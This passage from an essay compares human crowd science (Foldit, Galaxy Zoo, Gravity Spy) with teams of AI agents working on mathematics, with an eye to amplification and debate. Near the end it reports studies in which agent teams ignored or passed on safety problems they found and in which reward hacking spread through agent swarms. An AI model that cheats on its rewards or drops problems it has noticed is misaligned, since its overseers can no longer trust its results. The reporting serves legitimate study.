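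Players still do work of this kind. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, published in 2025, describes 58 puzzles in which players tried to improve structures in a public database. Each puzzle received about 80,000 solutions. Most of the winning players interviewed had combined manual work with automatic tools, but some had used only scripts, which suggests that programs could do more of the work.

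Foldit players have also begun designing small molecules that might lead to drugs. In *Drugit* (2025), they proposed several thousand molecules over ten rounds, and a panel of experts helped choose which ones to make. One molecule attached to its target protein the way its designer had intended.

In Eterna, researchers asked players to design RNA sensors that respond to several molecules at once. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) explains that the researchers split each challenge into smaller puzzles, such as designing one sensor that switches on and another that switches off. Eterna's laboratory also tests designs made by AI. In one round, the developers of *gRNAde*, an AI program for designing RNA, submitted 20 designs for each of ten shapes.

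These projects suggest that players are still useful, which is a much weaker claim than saying they outperform current AI. An automatic score helps an AI system at least as much as it helps a person, because the system can practise on far more puzzles.

### Building on others or choosing the best

A crowd can use a score to choose the best of many separate attempts, or to let each person build on the best result so far. Most of these games' successes involved both, but the distinction matters for whether a group can do better than any of its members could alone.

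Choosing the best solution works well when a small share of people can solve the whole problem. If each player has an 8 per cent chance of swapping the two strands, as in the 2010 puzzle, the chance that at least one of 50 players will do it is 1 − 0.92<sup>50</sup>, or about 98 per cent, and nobody has to know in advance who it will be. But the solution is still one person's work, so selection alone can't take the group beyond its best member. Quantum Moves mostly worked like this, with an algorithm to improve the results. Protein design also relied heavily on selection, since the researchers tested only about one in 70,000 models. Jensen and colleagues note that only a small fraction of Foldit's players make a scientific contribution, after a lot of practice, so the game is partly a way of finding talented people.

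Chaining can do more. Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and each try has a one in 100 chance of finding the next one. If everyone has to start from the beginning, with one try at each improvement, only one person in a million will find all three. If the score reveals each improvement and the next person can start from there, the group needs about 300 tries on average. But a single patient player could save their progress in the same way. Passing the work to someone else changes the final result only if people are good at different things. This seems to be true in Foldit, where some players specialise in the early stages of a puzzle and others in the finishing touches. The Contenders' model of the monkey-virus enzyme is the best example in these games of a chain that may have done better than its best member could have alone.

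This kind of chain works only if the score rises at every handover. If a player had stopped halfway through swapping the two strands, the model would have scored worse than before, and the next player would probably have gone back to the earlier version. One player had to finish the swap or explain the plan well enough for someone else to continue.

Foldit also scored the protein as a whole, so when mimi moved the loop, it immediately recalculated the energy of the complete model. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had no such check on the whole argument.

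## Galaxy Zoo: discoveries outside the assigned task

Galaxy Zoo, which opened in July 2007, asked the public to sort nearly 900,000 galaxies by shape, because there were too many for astronomers to inspect. Each galaxy was a self-contained sub-task that a volunteer could finish in a few seconds, whereas a Foldit player could spend hours on one protein. The volunteers' combined answers were about as good as those of experts. But some of the project's most famous discoveries were things nobody had asked the volunteers to look for.

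### One galaxy and six buttons

The images came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which had photographed about a quarter of the sky. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes the task. Volunteers read a short tutorial and had to classify at least 12 of 15 standard galaxies correctly. The website then showed them one randomly chosen galaxy at a time, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and "star or don't know". The two spiral directions were included partly to test a claim that more spirals turn one way than the other, but volunteers didn't need to know that.

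More than 100,000 people took part, and the average galaxy received about 38 votes. The researchers gave less weight to people who often disagreed with everyone else. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) explain in *Galaxy Zoo 2* how this weighting worked in the project's second version. That version first asked volunteers whether a galaxy was smooth, had features or a disk, or was really a star or an image fault. Suppose that 28 of 40 people answer "smooth", eight answer "features" and four answer "star". Each person's consistency score is the share of people who agreed with them about each option, averaged over the three options. Since 70 per cent chose "smooth", 80 per cent did not choose "features" and 90 per cent did not choose "star", somebody who answered "smooth" scores (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8. Somebody who answered "star" scores (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4.

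The researchers averaged each person's scores over all their answers. Votes from people who averaged 0.6 or more counted in full, and votes from people with a lower average, κ, were multiplied by (κ / 0.6)<sup>8.5</sup>. If the four people who answered "star" have averages of 0.5, each of their votes counts for about 0.21, and the share for "smooth" rises from 70 to 76 per cent. About 95 per cent of volunteers kept their full weight, so the scheme mainly reduced the influence of a few people who seemed to answer at random.

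The volunteers' classifications agreed well with those of experts. In the first version, Lintott and colleagues compared the volunteers' most reliable classifications with spirals that one astronomer had picked out by eye. The volunteers classified 2,491 of the 2,498 as spirals. They disagreed with him about the direction of ten, and a second look showed that he had been wrong about all ten. In the second version, at least 90 per cent of the classifications agreed with those of professionals.

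Voting could not correct errors that most volunteers shared. Lintott and colleagues warned that their weighting favours the majority even when it is wrong. Tests with mirror images showed that volunteers were biased towards answering "anticlockwise".

The crowd's main advantages were speed and reliability. At five seconds per image, one person could look at every galaxy once in about 1,240 hours, but matching the crowd's 38 votes per galaxy would take some 25 years of full-time work, and the votes would not be independent. Adding volunteers produced more votes, but always among the same six categories, which astronomers had chosen in advance. The catalogue did help astronomers find unexpected things, such as a large number of red spirals (most spirals are blue), but they found these by comparing the galaxies' shapes with their colours, which was not part of the volunteers' task.

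### Hanny's Voorwerp

Within weeks of the launch, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a blue smear below a spiral galaxy she was classifying, IC 2497. She asked about it on the project's forum, and it became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, after the Dutch word for "object". According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a review of the project, at least one other volunteer had seen it before her, but she was the first to ask about it.

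Volunteers could not report the smear with any of the six buttons. The right answer for this image was "spiral", so the votes would not have revealed the smear even if every volunteer who saw the image had noticed it. The survey's measurements did show something unusual, because the smear was bright through only one of five colour filters. But the survey's software had recorded it as six separate objects, and no one had made further observations of it.

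Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in another paper titled *Galaxy Zoo*, observed the smear with several ground-based telescopes and an ultraviolet and X-ray satellite. It was a huge cloud of glowing gas at about the same distance as the galaxy, but they could not find a source bright enough to make it glow. They argued that the galaxy had once contained a quasar, an extremely bright region around a black hole, which had faded within the past 100,000 years. Light emitted before it faded was still reaching the cloud. They could not rule out that the quasar was still shining behind dust, but a later study with the Hubble Space Telescope, Keel, Lintott and colleagues (2012), *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar*, also treated it as having faded. Van Arkel is a co-author of both papers. She had noticed the object and asked about it, while the explanation depended on new measurements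 and a good deal of physics.

### The green peas

Van Arkel also started a forum thread as a joke, called "Give peas a chance", where volunteers posted pictures of small, round, bright green objects. After four months Kevin Schawinski, one of the project's astronomers, explained that one of these objects looked green because its oxygen was giving off very strong light at a particular wavelength. Rick Nowell, a volunteer, then went through about 300 pictures in the thread and found 67 objects with the same feature in their spectra. Another volunteer, starry nite, wrote six criteria for a true pea, and a third, FermatsBrother, wrote a database query to find more.

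In the spring of 2008 the thread stalled. Nowell had found a few of the objects in published papers, but nobody had described them as a class, and the volunteers did not know how to find out what the objects were or whether the class was new. In July Carolin Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, began investigating.

In *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) compared the colours of about 100 of the volunteers' peas with those of 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars. This gave them precise colour limits, which they used to find 251 peas in the survey's data. The survey's software had labelled 215 of them as stars. Of the 112 with good enough spectra, 80 were galaxies forming new stars, many of them extremely quickly for their small size.

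The volunteers contributed more here than they did with the Voorwerp, because they put together the category themselves, with a hint from Schawinski. The website had shown the peas one at a time to different people, and the volunteers saw the category only when they compared them. The effort was uneven, however, as 13 of the 105 people who posted in the thread over 11 months wrote almost 80 per cent of the posts.

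### Boyajian's star

Planet Hunters, a related project, asked volunteers to look for planets in data from NASA's Kepler space telescope. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, usually for a few hours. Each volunteer saw a graph of one star's brightness over 30 days and marked any such dips.

In *Planet Hunters X*, Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues (2015) report that volunteers noticed a four-day, 0.5 per cent dip in the brightness of the star KIC 8462852 in the first few months of data. The volunteers described the dip as "bizarre" and a "giant transit", and kept discussing the star on the project's forum, Talk, as more data came out. About two years into the mission, the star's brightness fell by 15 per cent, and near the end it dimmed repeatedly, once by more than 20 per cent. A planet the size of Jupiter would block only about 1 per cent of the light from a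 star like the Sun.

Four years of data make about 49 segments of 30 days, and the star looked normal in most of them, so somebody who saw only one segment could not have known how strange it was. Tabetha Boyajian, an astronomer then at Yale, and her colleagues had to rule out faults in the telescope and the data processing. They also took spectra, which showed an otherwise ordinary star. Their preferred explanation was a cloud of fragments from a broken-up comet or similar body. But according to *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (2021), none of the proposed explanations had been fully satisfactory.

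A simple program could have found the star too. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) describes how Boyajian's team later searched Kepler's data for any star that had dimmed by more than 10 per cent for at least an hour and a half. The program found over 1,000, and people had to look at the graphs to see that all except this one were pairs of stars that eclipse each other or stars with large dark spots. So the search itself was easy once somebody knew what to look for.

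The three discoveries needed different amounts of conversation. Van Arkel needed only one image and somewhere to ask about it. The peas required people to compare many images, and Boyajian's star required them to follow one object for years. A single astronomer with enough patience to look at everything could have done all of this. But if the volunteers had only cast separate votes, with no place to talk, they would have missed all three discoveries.

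### Would a "something odd" button have been enough?

The first Galaxy Zoo form may just have been badly designed. The second version asked about every galaxy, "Is there anything odd?" Volunteers who answered yes could choose a ring, a lens or arc, a disturbed galaxy, an irregular galaxy, a merger, a dust lane or "other".

Researchers use the answers to test anomaly-detection software. *AnomalyMatch* (2025), for example, counts a galaxy as anomalous if 90 per cent of volunteers called it odd. But as *Astronomaly* (2020) points out, volunteers called many different types of object odd. If somebody answers "other", an astronomer knows which image to look at but not what the person noticed. The 90 per cent rule also excludes anything that only a few people recognise.

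A later project tested what such a rule might miss. In *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,000 volunteers some 200,000 images and asked them to click on any galaxies they found particularly interesting. At least ten people saw each image. Among the images that volunteers also discussed on the forum, obvious features such as mergers and rings tended to get a larger share of clicks than gravitational lenses (in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it), but the lenses tended to attract more comments. Unlike Galaxy Zoo, which weighted its votes the opposite way, Mantha and colleagues concluded that researchers should not dismiss images with few clicks, because one person who knows what a lens looks like may be enough to spot one.

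Gravity Spy volunteers sort "glitches", short bursts of noise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Since the project began in 2016, they have been able to answer "None of the Above" if a glitch fits no known class, as *Gravity Spy* (2016) explains. They have done so for tens of thousands of glitches. According to *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization* (2021), volunteers must then group similar glitches, show that the group is distinct and common enough to matter, and write a proposal for a new class. One proposal, called Sparrow, led to a class now known as Crown or fast scattering. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) reports that after researchers retrained the project's software to recognise this class, about 27 per cent of the glitches at LIGO's Louisiana detector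 fell into it.

The volunteers sometimes find the cause as well. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed class of glitches that looked like a field of flames. Nearly all of them occurred within one hour in August 2024, but the website doesn't show glitches in strict order of time. Volunteers still collected examples, read LIGO's public logs and suggested that a calibration device had malfunctioned. The researchers' own investigation supported this explanation. For another proposed class, volunteers gathered the examples and the researchers traced 90 per cent of those from Louisiana to thunderstorms. The software had put most of the glitches in both groups into existing classes. However, only a few of Gravity Spy's 37,000 volunteers look for new classes.

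A button for marking anomalies helps to collect them, and astronomers might well have found the Voorwerp with one if they had checked images that only one or two people marked. It would have helped less with the peas, since somebody still had to notice what they had in common. On Planet Hunters, a volunteer might simply have marked the first "giant transit" as a transit.

The instructions that make a sub-task reliable may also affect what people notice. In *The training–discovery paradox*, Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues (2026) classified 206 discoveries made by volunteers. When a project had taught people explicit rules, 13 per cent of the discoveries fell outside its stated objectives, compared with 56 per cent when people had no training. This is weak evidence, because the trained volunteers were mostly on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, while the untrained volunteers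 mostly recorded birds and other wildlife on other sites. But in the researchers' eye-tracking experiment, people who had learned explicit rules looked 34 per cent less often at features the rules didn't mention. They also tended to describe unfamiliar objects by the features that were missing, such as blue wings, rather than by those that were new.

Experience seems to have the opposite effect in some projects. Mantha and colleagues found that giving extra weight to people who had classified many ordinary galaxies ranked rare objects, including gravitational lenses, higher. Gravity Spy's new classes also come from its advanced volunteers. Perhaps a short list of rules narrows people's attention, while long experience teaches them what is normal. A contributor with only 15 minutes to answer one question would learn the rules but wouldn't gain that experience.

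### When software chooses the images

In many projects, volunteers now see only some of the images. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), which presents classifications of 41,000 galaxies from the Cosmic Dawn survey, describes a program called Zoobot that learned from earlier votes. Zoobot classifies the simplest galaxies and leaves the harder ones to people. The paper lists chance discovery among the advantages of using volunteers, but this arrangement could make some discoveries less likely. IC 2497 looked like an ordinary spiral, so if a program had judged only the galaxy, van Arkel might never have seen the image.

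Software can also extend the volunteers' work to far more images. Galaxy Zoo (2026) reports that volunteers found bright clumps in more than 7,000 galaxies, and that a model trained on their results then found clumps in 34,246. However, astronomers had already decided to look for clumps, so the larger search did not address a new question.

Finding new questions gets harder as surveys grow. *SNAD* (2026) cites the green peas as the kind of discovery that becomes less likely when people can inspect only a small part of the data. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) proposes using programs to search for unusual objects instead. But unusual images are not always interesting. Mantha and colleagues found almost no correlation between their program's overall anomaly score for an image and the share of volunteers who clicked on it. The program was poor at separating real objects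 from image faults, which volunteers were better at ignoring.

Their program produced only numbers. A current AI model could also write down what looks odd about an image, and other copies of the model could compare the descriptions and look for more examples. That would be much closer to what the volunteers did in the pea thread.

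## Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and take many steps towards a goal without waiting for a person. A team of agents running copies of one model is closer to HCH than any human group. In September 2026, such a team solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official problem description has four versions, A to D, and proving any one of them is enough. Proving A or B would show that flows always stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a flow can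 blow up under a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Lean has checked the proof.

OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. It started on 1 September with all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, by showing that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved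 agents from the other problems to it and gave them the Euler proof to work from.

The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to summarize the most useful ideas from every group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received one of these summaries. It had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (word-pieces) of output. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

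So people chose the problems, decided which versions to give to which groups, and moved the agents when one result looked promising. Codex did roughly what Gowers and Tao did in Polymath1 when they summarised the thread. OpenAI did not explain how the 10,000 agents split up the proof, so it is unclear whether they worked on separate lemmas or whether a few produced most of the proof after the others had ruled out bad approaches.

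OpenAI also did not report what one agent could do with the same amount of computing. This would be hard to test, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work for one agent. A more practical test would run 10,000 agents that cannot communicate and see whether any of them finds the proof. If one did, the team's success would mostly come from the number of attempts, as with a Foldit puzzle that 8 per cent of players can solve. The Euler result took less than 1 per cent as many agent-hours, which suggests the model was already very strong in small groups.

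Cost is another obstacle to such tests. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The software developer Simon Willison got the same figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public rates to the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost about $6.5 million.

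### Whose idea it was

The OpenAI team and two mathematicians working on a similar problem both relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most researchers in the field were using computer simulations to look for a blowup. Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct one without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised.

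The two of them build an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations and needs only a smooth outside force, but together the layers form a solution that blows up. The combined force may not be smooth, though, and the Millennium Prize problem requires a smooth one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining problem was to arrange the layers so that the total force stays smooth.

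Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did this for the Euler equations on 15 August 2026, with much help from AI models. They had not published their result when rumours of it reached OpenAI, which says the rumours prompted its own effort. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was working with smooth forces, and because he had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

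OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, but at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem...*, the company said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

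Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, said the agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge. But the agents' Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the method's originators had published their work, so the resemblance does not show copying.

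If OpenAI's denial is entirely correct, the agents took a published strategy and overcame an obstacle that had stopped its inventors, which is a remarkable achievement. But the strategy came from two people who had worked on it for years, and we cannot tell whether the last step came from one agent or developed from many partial ideas. If the model did learn something from Buckmaster's drafts, even less of the key idea came from the agents.

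### One model and an old question about distances

A few months earlier, a single model working alone had solved a prominent problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup>, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

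In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. It then used existing theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but it was a great surprise that they applied to this problem. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thought that every mathematician in his area had tried the problem.

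The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not added software for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this result was the best of several attempts, and the company did not say how many runs the first proof took. Even so, a single run of one model found an idea that researchers in the field had missed.

One of the main arguments for teams is that they are supposed to be good at combining knowledge from distant areas. Failing to do this may be why Polymath10 missed the computer scientists' work on sunflowers. The argument is weaker for teams of AI agents, because a model that has learned both geometry and number theory already has the knowledge in one place, and copies of it all start with the same knowledge.

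### The Riemann hypothesis

One mathematician, Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, with one company's model, Anthropic's Claude. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a contrast that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine drew between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results of October. Alpöge chose the line of attack by working out how two ideas combined in a simpler setting. Claude supplied much of the technical mastery and, by Alpöge's account, was far ahead of him near the end.

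Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He compiled all of them on his university's servers and had a second, independently written program check the 1.5 million definitions and theorems involved, with no errors. He also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

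Almost certainly, nobody had the whole proof in mind when it appeared. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, and 17 million lines are far more than a model can process at once. Claude must have written the proof in pieces, which Lean then accepted as a whole. Taken literally, this is the outcome that proponents of factored cognition hope for: a sound result too large for any contributor to keep in mind at once.

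However, most of that length was unnecessary. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Their proof also passed Rubinstein's checks. It is more than 200 times shorter than the first and only about twice as long as the busy beaver proof, so a specialist could read it, given enough time. The first proof therefore shows that a model and a proof checker can manage a very long argument in pieces, but not that these theorems needed an argument too long for one mind.

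Understanding is taking longer. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a 265-page draft guide to the proof of the original hypothesis. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements. It proves none of these outright, so readers have to consult the Lean code for the rest.

The effort to shorten the proof was also divided into small pieces. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers and their AI tools cut the original from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million in about six days. The readable edition of Sernau's rewrite, which Dehaye counts at 478,000 lines, then replaced it. Over the next two days, participants merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and theorems that the main result depends on fell by only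 1.5 per cent.

Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where small edits help little and a larger change is needed. This resembles the two swapped strands in Foldit, which players could fix only by temporarily making the model worse. But his evidence covers only two days, and many of the changes may have been meant to make the proof clearer rather than shorter. He had also been working on his own shorter version, so he had reason to think a different approach was needed.

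### A chain of people and programs

The solution to Erdős problem 1026 is a much smaller result, but each step is easy to follow. *The story of Erdős problem #1026*, a December 2025 blog post by Terence Tao, gives its history. The problem can be stated as a game. Alice divides some coins into n piles of different sizes and lines them up, and Bob may take any set of piles whose sizes only rise or only fall from left to right. The problem is to find what share of the coins Bob can be sure of getting.

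Suppose four piles of nearly equal size are lined up in the order second smallest, smallest, largest, second largest. No three of them steadily rise or fall in size, so Bob can take only two piles, or about half of the coins.

Erdős's 1975 version of the problem was too vague to answer. In September 2025 Desmond Weisenberg proposed a precise version on a website devoted to Erdős's problems, and Stijn Cambie worked out the answer for small numbers of piles. Cambie's results suggested that with k<sup>2</sup> piles, Bob can always get a share of 1/k. In December Boris Alexeev gave this conjecture to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it in Lean. Koishi Chan soon found a short proof from a classic theorem.

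Tao then used AlphaEvolve, a search program from Google DeepMind, to look for good strategies for Alice with other numbers of piles. The results suggested a general formula, in which Bob's share is k/(k<sup>2</sup> + a) when there are k<sup>2</sup> + 2a + 1 piles and a is a whole number between −k and k. For seven piles, k is 2 and a is 1, so he gets two fifths. Lawrence Wu noticed a connection with an old problem about packing small squares into a large one, and a recent theorem on that problem supplied the missing part of the proof.

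Nobody planned this division of labour, and work passed between contributors far more easily than in Ought's relay. Each contributor left something the next could use without retracing their reasoning, such as a clear question, a list of values or a checked proof. But everyone could see the entire problem, which fits in a few sentences. Wu's step also depended on recognising that two problems were related, which is hard to imagine anyone assigning as a sub-task. One of the participants might have been able to finish it alone with the same tools and a few more weeks.

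### Errors in long chains

Long tasks are difficult for agents because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent. The chance falls below half after 69 steps. According to Fortune (2025), many companies try to deal with this by giving each step to a separate agent, sometimes with another agent to check it, but the extra agents can make the work too expensive to be worth automating.

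Splitting up the work does not remove errors by itself, since 1,000 separate agents have as many chances to fail. It does make it possible to check each step before the next one begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this by voting. They asked a model the same small question again and again, starting afresh each time, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

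p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

With p at 99 per cent, each extra vote in the required lead makes a mistake about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong step | All 1,000 steps right | All 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 34% |
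| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of four also requires few votes, only slightly more than four on average, because the model nearly always gives the right answer.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution at once had usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. With one move per call and a vote on each move, fairly small models completed all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error.

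The experiment is good evidence that contributors who see almost nothing of a task can carry out a very long plan. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the split in advance. They assumed the steps were already defined, and called finding good decompositions a separate open question. For this puzzle, the answer has long been known. You alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can print the whole solution.

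They call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a team solved a problem a single agent could not. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a single agent. One copy of the model could have answered every question in turn if it cleared its memory each time and kept a note of the current position. The advantage came from answering short questions with a cleared memory and voting repeatedly, rather than from having many contributors.

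Voting also requires that the right answer be more popular than any wrong one. If the model gives the right answer to a step 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, accepting the first answer to lead by four votes gives the right result about 16 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared errors by discarding answers that showed signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. That would not have helped the judges in Ought's film-review experiment, who gave clear answers but tended to overlook the same missing evidence.

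### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by a group at Google, applies the best-member baseline to AI agents across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents given work by a coordinator, agents talking directly to each other, and agents with both a coordinator and direct discussion. All of them had the same tools, prompts and amount of computing.

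Teams helped when their structure suited the task. The study's first version, which covered 180 combinations, found that a coordinated team did about 81 per cent better than one agent at financial analysis. One agent can examine a company's sales while another looks at its costs, and the coordinator can put their findings together. Agents that talked to each other did about 9 per cent better than one agent at finding information on the web. But on planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Each action there changes which materials are left, so an agent cannot plan its part without knowing what the others have done.

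Teams also tended to help less, or to do harm, once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that pattern holds, there will be less reason to use teams on any given task as models improve, though teams may still be useful on harder tasks.

A later study from Stanford University was less favourable to teams. According to CoderLegion's *Stanford Refutes Multi-Agent AI*, the researchers compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. They tested three families of models and gave the single agent and the teams equal token budgets, ranging from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The single agent was more accurate in all three families and used less computing. Earlier tests had often let teams use two to four times as many tokens as the single agent, which could explain many of the advantages reported for teams.

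The researchers' explanation relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. When agents pass along summaries of a document, each handover can lose information about the document but cannot add any. This is correct, though it doesn't settle whether teams are useful. A proof adds no information to the axioms, but somebody still has to find it. An agent that receives a good summary may do more with its limited attention than one that has to read everything.

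The budgets were also tiny. OpenAI's agents used 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, 13 million times the largest of these budgets, and no model can fit that many in its context window. At that scale, even a single agent has to divide the work or write summaries. The Stanford result is therefore strong evidence against splitting up questions that one agent can handle comfortably, but much weaker evidence about problems that don't fit in one agent's context window.

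Coordination itself becomes a problem in larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building web applications. As teams grew, the number of tokens each agent used fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The team's total token use increased throughout.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a job takes W tokens of work, shared equally among n agents, and each agent uses c tokens to communicate with every other agent. Each agent then uses W/n + c(n − 1) tokens, which is lowest when n is √(W/c). If the minimum is at eight agents, W is 64c, and the team uses another 56c on communication, nearly half of its total of 120c. A team of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs of agents. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent only 2.7 million messages, so most pairs cannot have exchanged private messages.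 A team of that size needs shared documents or summaries, and whoever writes them strongly influences what everybody else works on.

### Problems that no member takes on

Teams of agents can also be less careful than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams often acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffused responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and they more often ignored the problems they found or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team.

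Both remedies that worked put one agent in charge of something that concerned the whole task. In HCH, only the person at the top sees the whole task. Someone further down who notices something worrying can mention it in an answer, but can't tell whether it matters or whether another branch has already dealt with it.

Bad habits can also spread. In the experiments in Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), 94 per cent of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Isolating agents would protect against this, since they cannot copy what they never see. It would also keep the votes in a scheme like Meyerson and colleagues' independent. But isolated agents cannot build on each other's ideas the way the groups working on Navier–Stokes did when OpenAI passed summaries between them.

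## What the stalls mean for amplification and debate

Several Polymath projects stalled because nobody had the idea they needed, even though able people could see the whole problem and discuss it freely. For amplification to work, a tree of isolated contributors would have to do better. Debate requires less of people, because an AI system proposes the answer and they only have to check it. But checking can also fail, because some arguments contain flaws nobody can find.

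### Insight that cannot be split

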